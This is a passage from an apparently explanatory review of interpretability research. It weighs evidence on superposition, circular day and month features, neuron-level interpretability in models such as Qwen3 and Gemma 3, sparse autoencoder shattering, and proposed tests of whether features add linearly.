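The score gives almost no information about whether features are one-dimensional, because the days of the week need seven centroids whether they lie on a circle or along seven separate directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* proposes a test for features that need several dimensions. A multidimensional feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds into features that never occur together. Days on a circle cannot be split in either way, so they are irreducible.

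The paper found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months as circles. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that those models use the circles to answer questions about adding days or months. In the paper's revised hypothesis, activations are still sums of many sparse features, but each feature can occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction.

An autoencoder can look like a one-hot code when a feature lies on a curved shape. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes *shattering*, in which the autoencoder uses a separate dictionary entry for each point on the shape. An autoencoder can also describe the whole shape with a few shared entries. In real networks, Goodfire found an intermediate pattern, in which entries cover overlapping parts of a shape. The number of dictionary entries is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features.

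The variance k-means explains also depends very little on the number of features relative to dimensions. When five of 500 perpendicular features are active, one centroid per feature explains 19.8% of the variance, compared with 19.9% when five of 1,000 are active. A layer with 512 dimensions would need superposition only for the 1,000 features. The k-means results are evidence about how freely features combine, so they can't refute superposition on their own.

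### Clean neurons and superposition

Several studies published in 2026 argue that individual MLP neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's feedforward blocks, are easier to interpret than researchers had believed. Heimersheim instead clustered activations from the *residual stream*, the running sum to which every block adds its output. Superposition could exist in one of these places and not in the other.

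In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several apparent meanings in the vision model InceptionV1. An influential example appeared to show the network spreading a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata says that no later neuron reads the combination. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. This estimate depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

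Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B made the same contribution, "John", on two unrelated prompts, one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

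These findings don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that, by construction, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to that stream. A model usually has far more neurons than residual dimensions, so if many neurons represent distinct features, their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

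Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also respond to several concepts without superposition, for example if the features are perpendicular but not aligned with individual neurons.

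Other studies measured how many neurons a model needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons form as sparse a set of features as autoencoder entries do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

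inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and counted the neurons they needed. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which is about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. If thousands of neurons contributed equally and independently, k-means would explain almost none of the variance. High k-means scores would require a few contributions to dominate or many neurons to vary together.

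The same study suggests that sorting tokens into groups can make neurons look more selective. In models that send each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts, the neurons in an expert seemed to respond to very few distinct tokens. But in two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means instead of by expert.

### Tests that would discriminate better

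A k-means experiment would be more informative if researchers measured error at many codebook sizes K and added the Gaussian control described earlier. If the activations form clusters, their error curve should fall below the Gaussian one and bend where K reaches the number of clusters.

This control might miss features in strong superposition. Shafran and colleagues measured three codebook sizes without it, and Abrahao used a similar control for next-token groups. Nobody appears to have used such a control across several codebook sizes.

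Researchers can also test whether features combine freely by building artificial activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built them from sparse autoencoder latents and measured how strongly GPT-2's final activations changed when researchers perturbed the artificial ones. Activations built from randomly selected latents did not behave like real ones. The match was close when the researchers controlled how many latents were active and how similar their directions were. This is evidence that features do not combine entirely freely, but it is compatible with features adding together.

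Tests of the number of features need a different design. In *Decomposing Activations into Features*, Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) proposed training pairs of networks, one of which keeps only the m largest activations in a layer. If this filter forces each feature onto its own neuron, the filtered network should perform as well as the unfiltered one only when there are no more features than neurons. They also suggested including some fixed random vectors in an autoencoder's dictionary to see whether it learns not to use them. Korznikov and colleagues tried a related experiment but restricted the whole dictionary, so the autoencoder had no unrestricted entries to prefer.

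Researchers can also test addition by intervening. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) used gradient descent to find vectors that change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. One vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

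These results show that later layers can respond very nonlinearly to a direction. They are weaker evidence about how the model builds activations from text, because the optimisation searched for vectors with these effects, and ordinary text may never produce them at those strengths. Hewitt replies that directions from autoencoders or averages of activations are no more natural, and asks critics to define "natural" precisely. He also accepts that the model may use some directions linearly.

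A test with ordinary text could avoid this dispute. Researchers would collect sports and legal texts in English and French but withhold the French legal texts. If language and topic add, the mean activation for the withheld group should be

French legal = French sport + English legal − English sport

The distance between this prediction and the true mean would measure how much addition misses. Houghton and colleagues measured a similar remainder for words and grammatical classes and found that it grew across the layers, so addition was not exact in that case.

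The withheld texts would also test whether a code can represent new combinations of features. If features add, k-means should do much worse on these texts than on the others, while a sparse code with the right dictionary should do about equally well on both. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial activations, and autoencoders failed even though the features added. Researchers testing a language model would therefore need to fit the coefficients separately for each activation and check the dictionary before they could attribute a failure to the model's representation.
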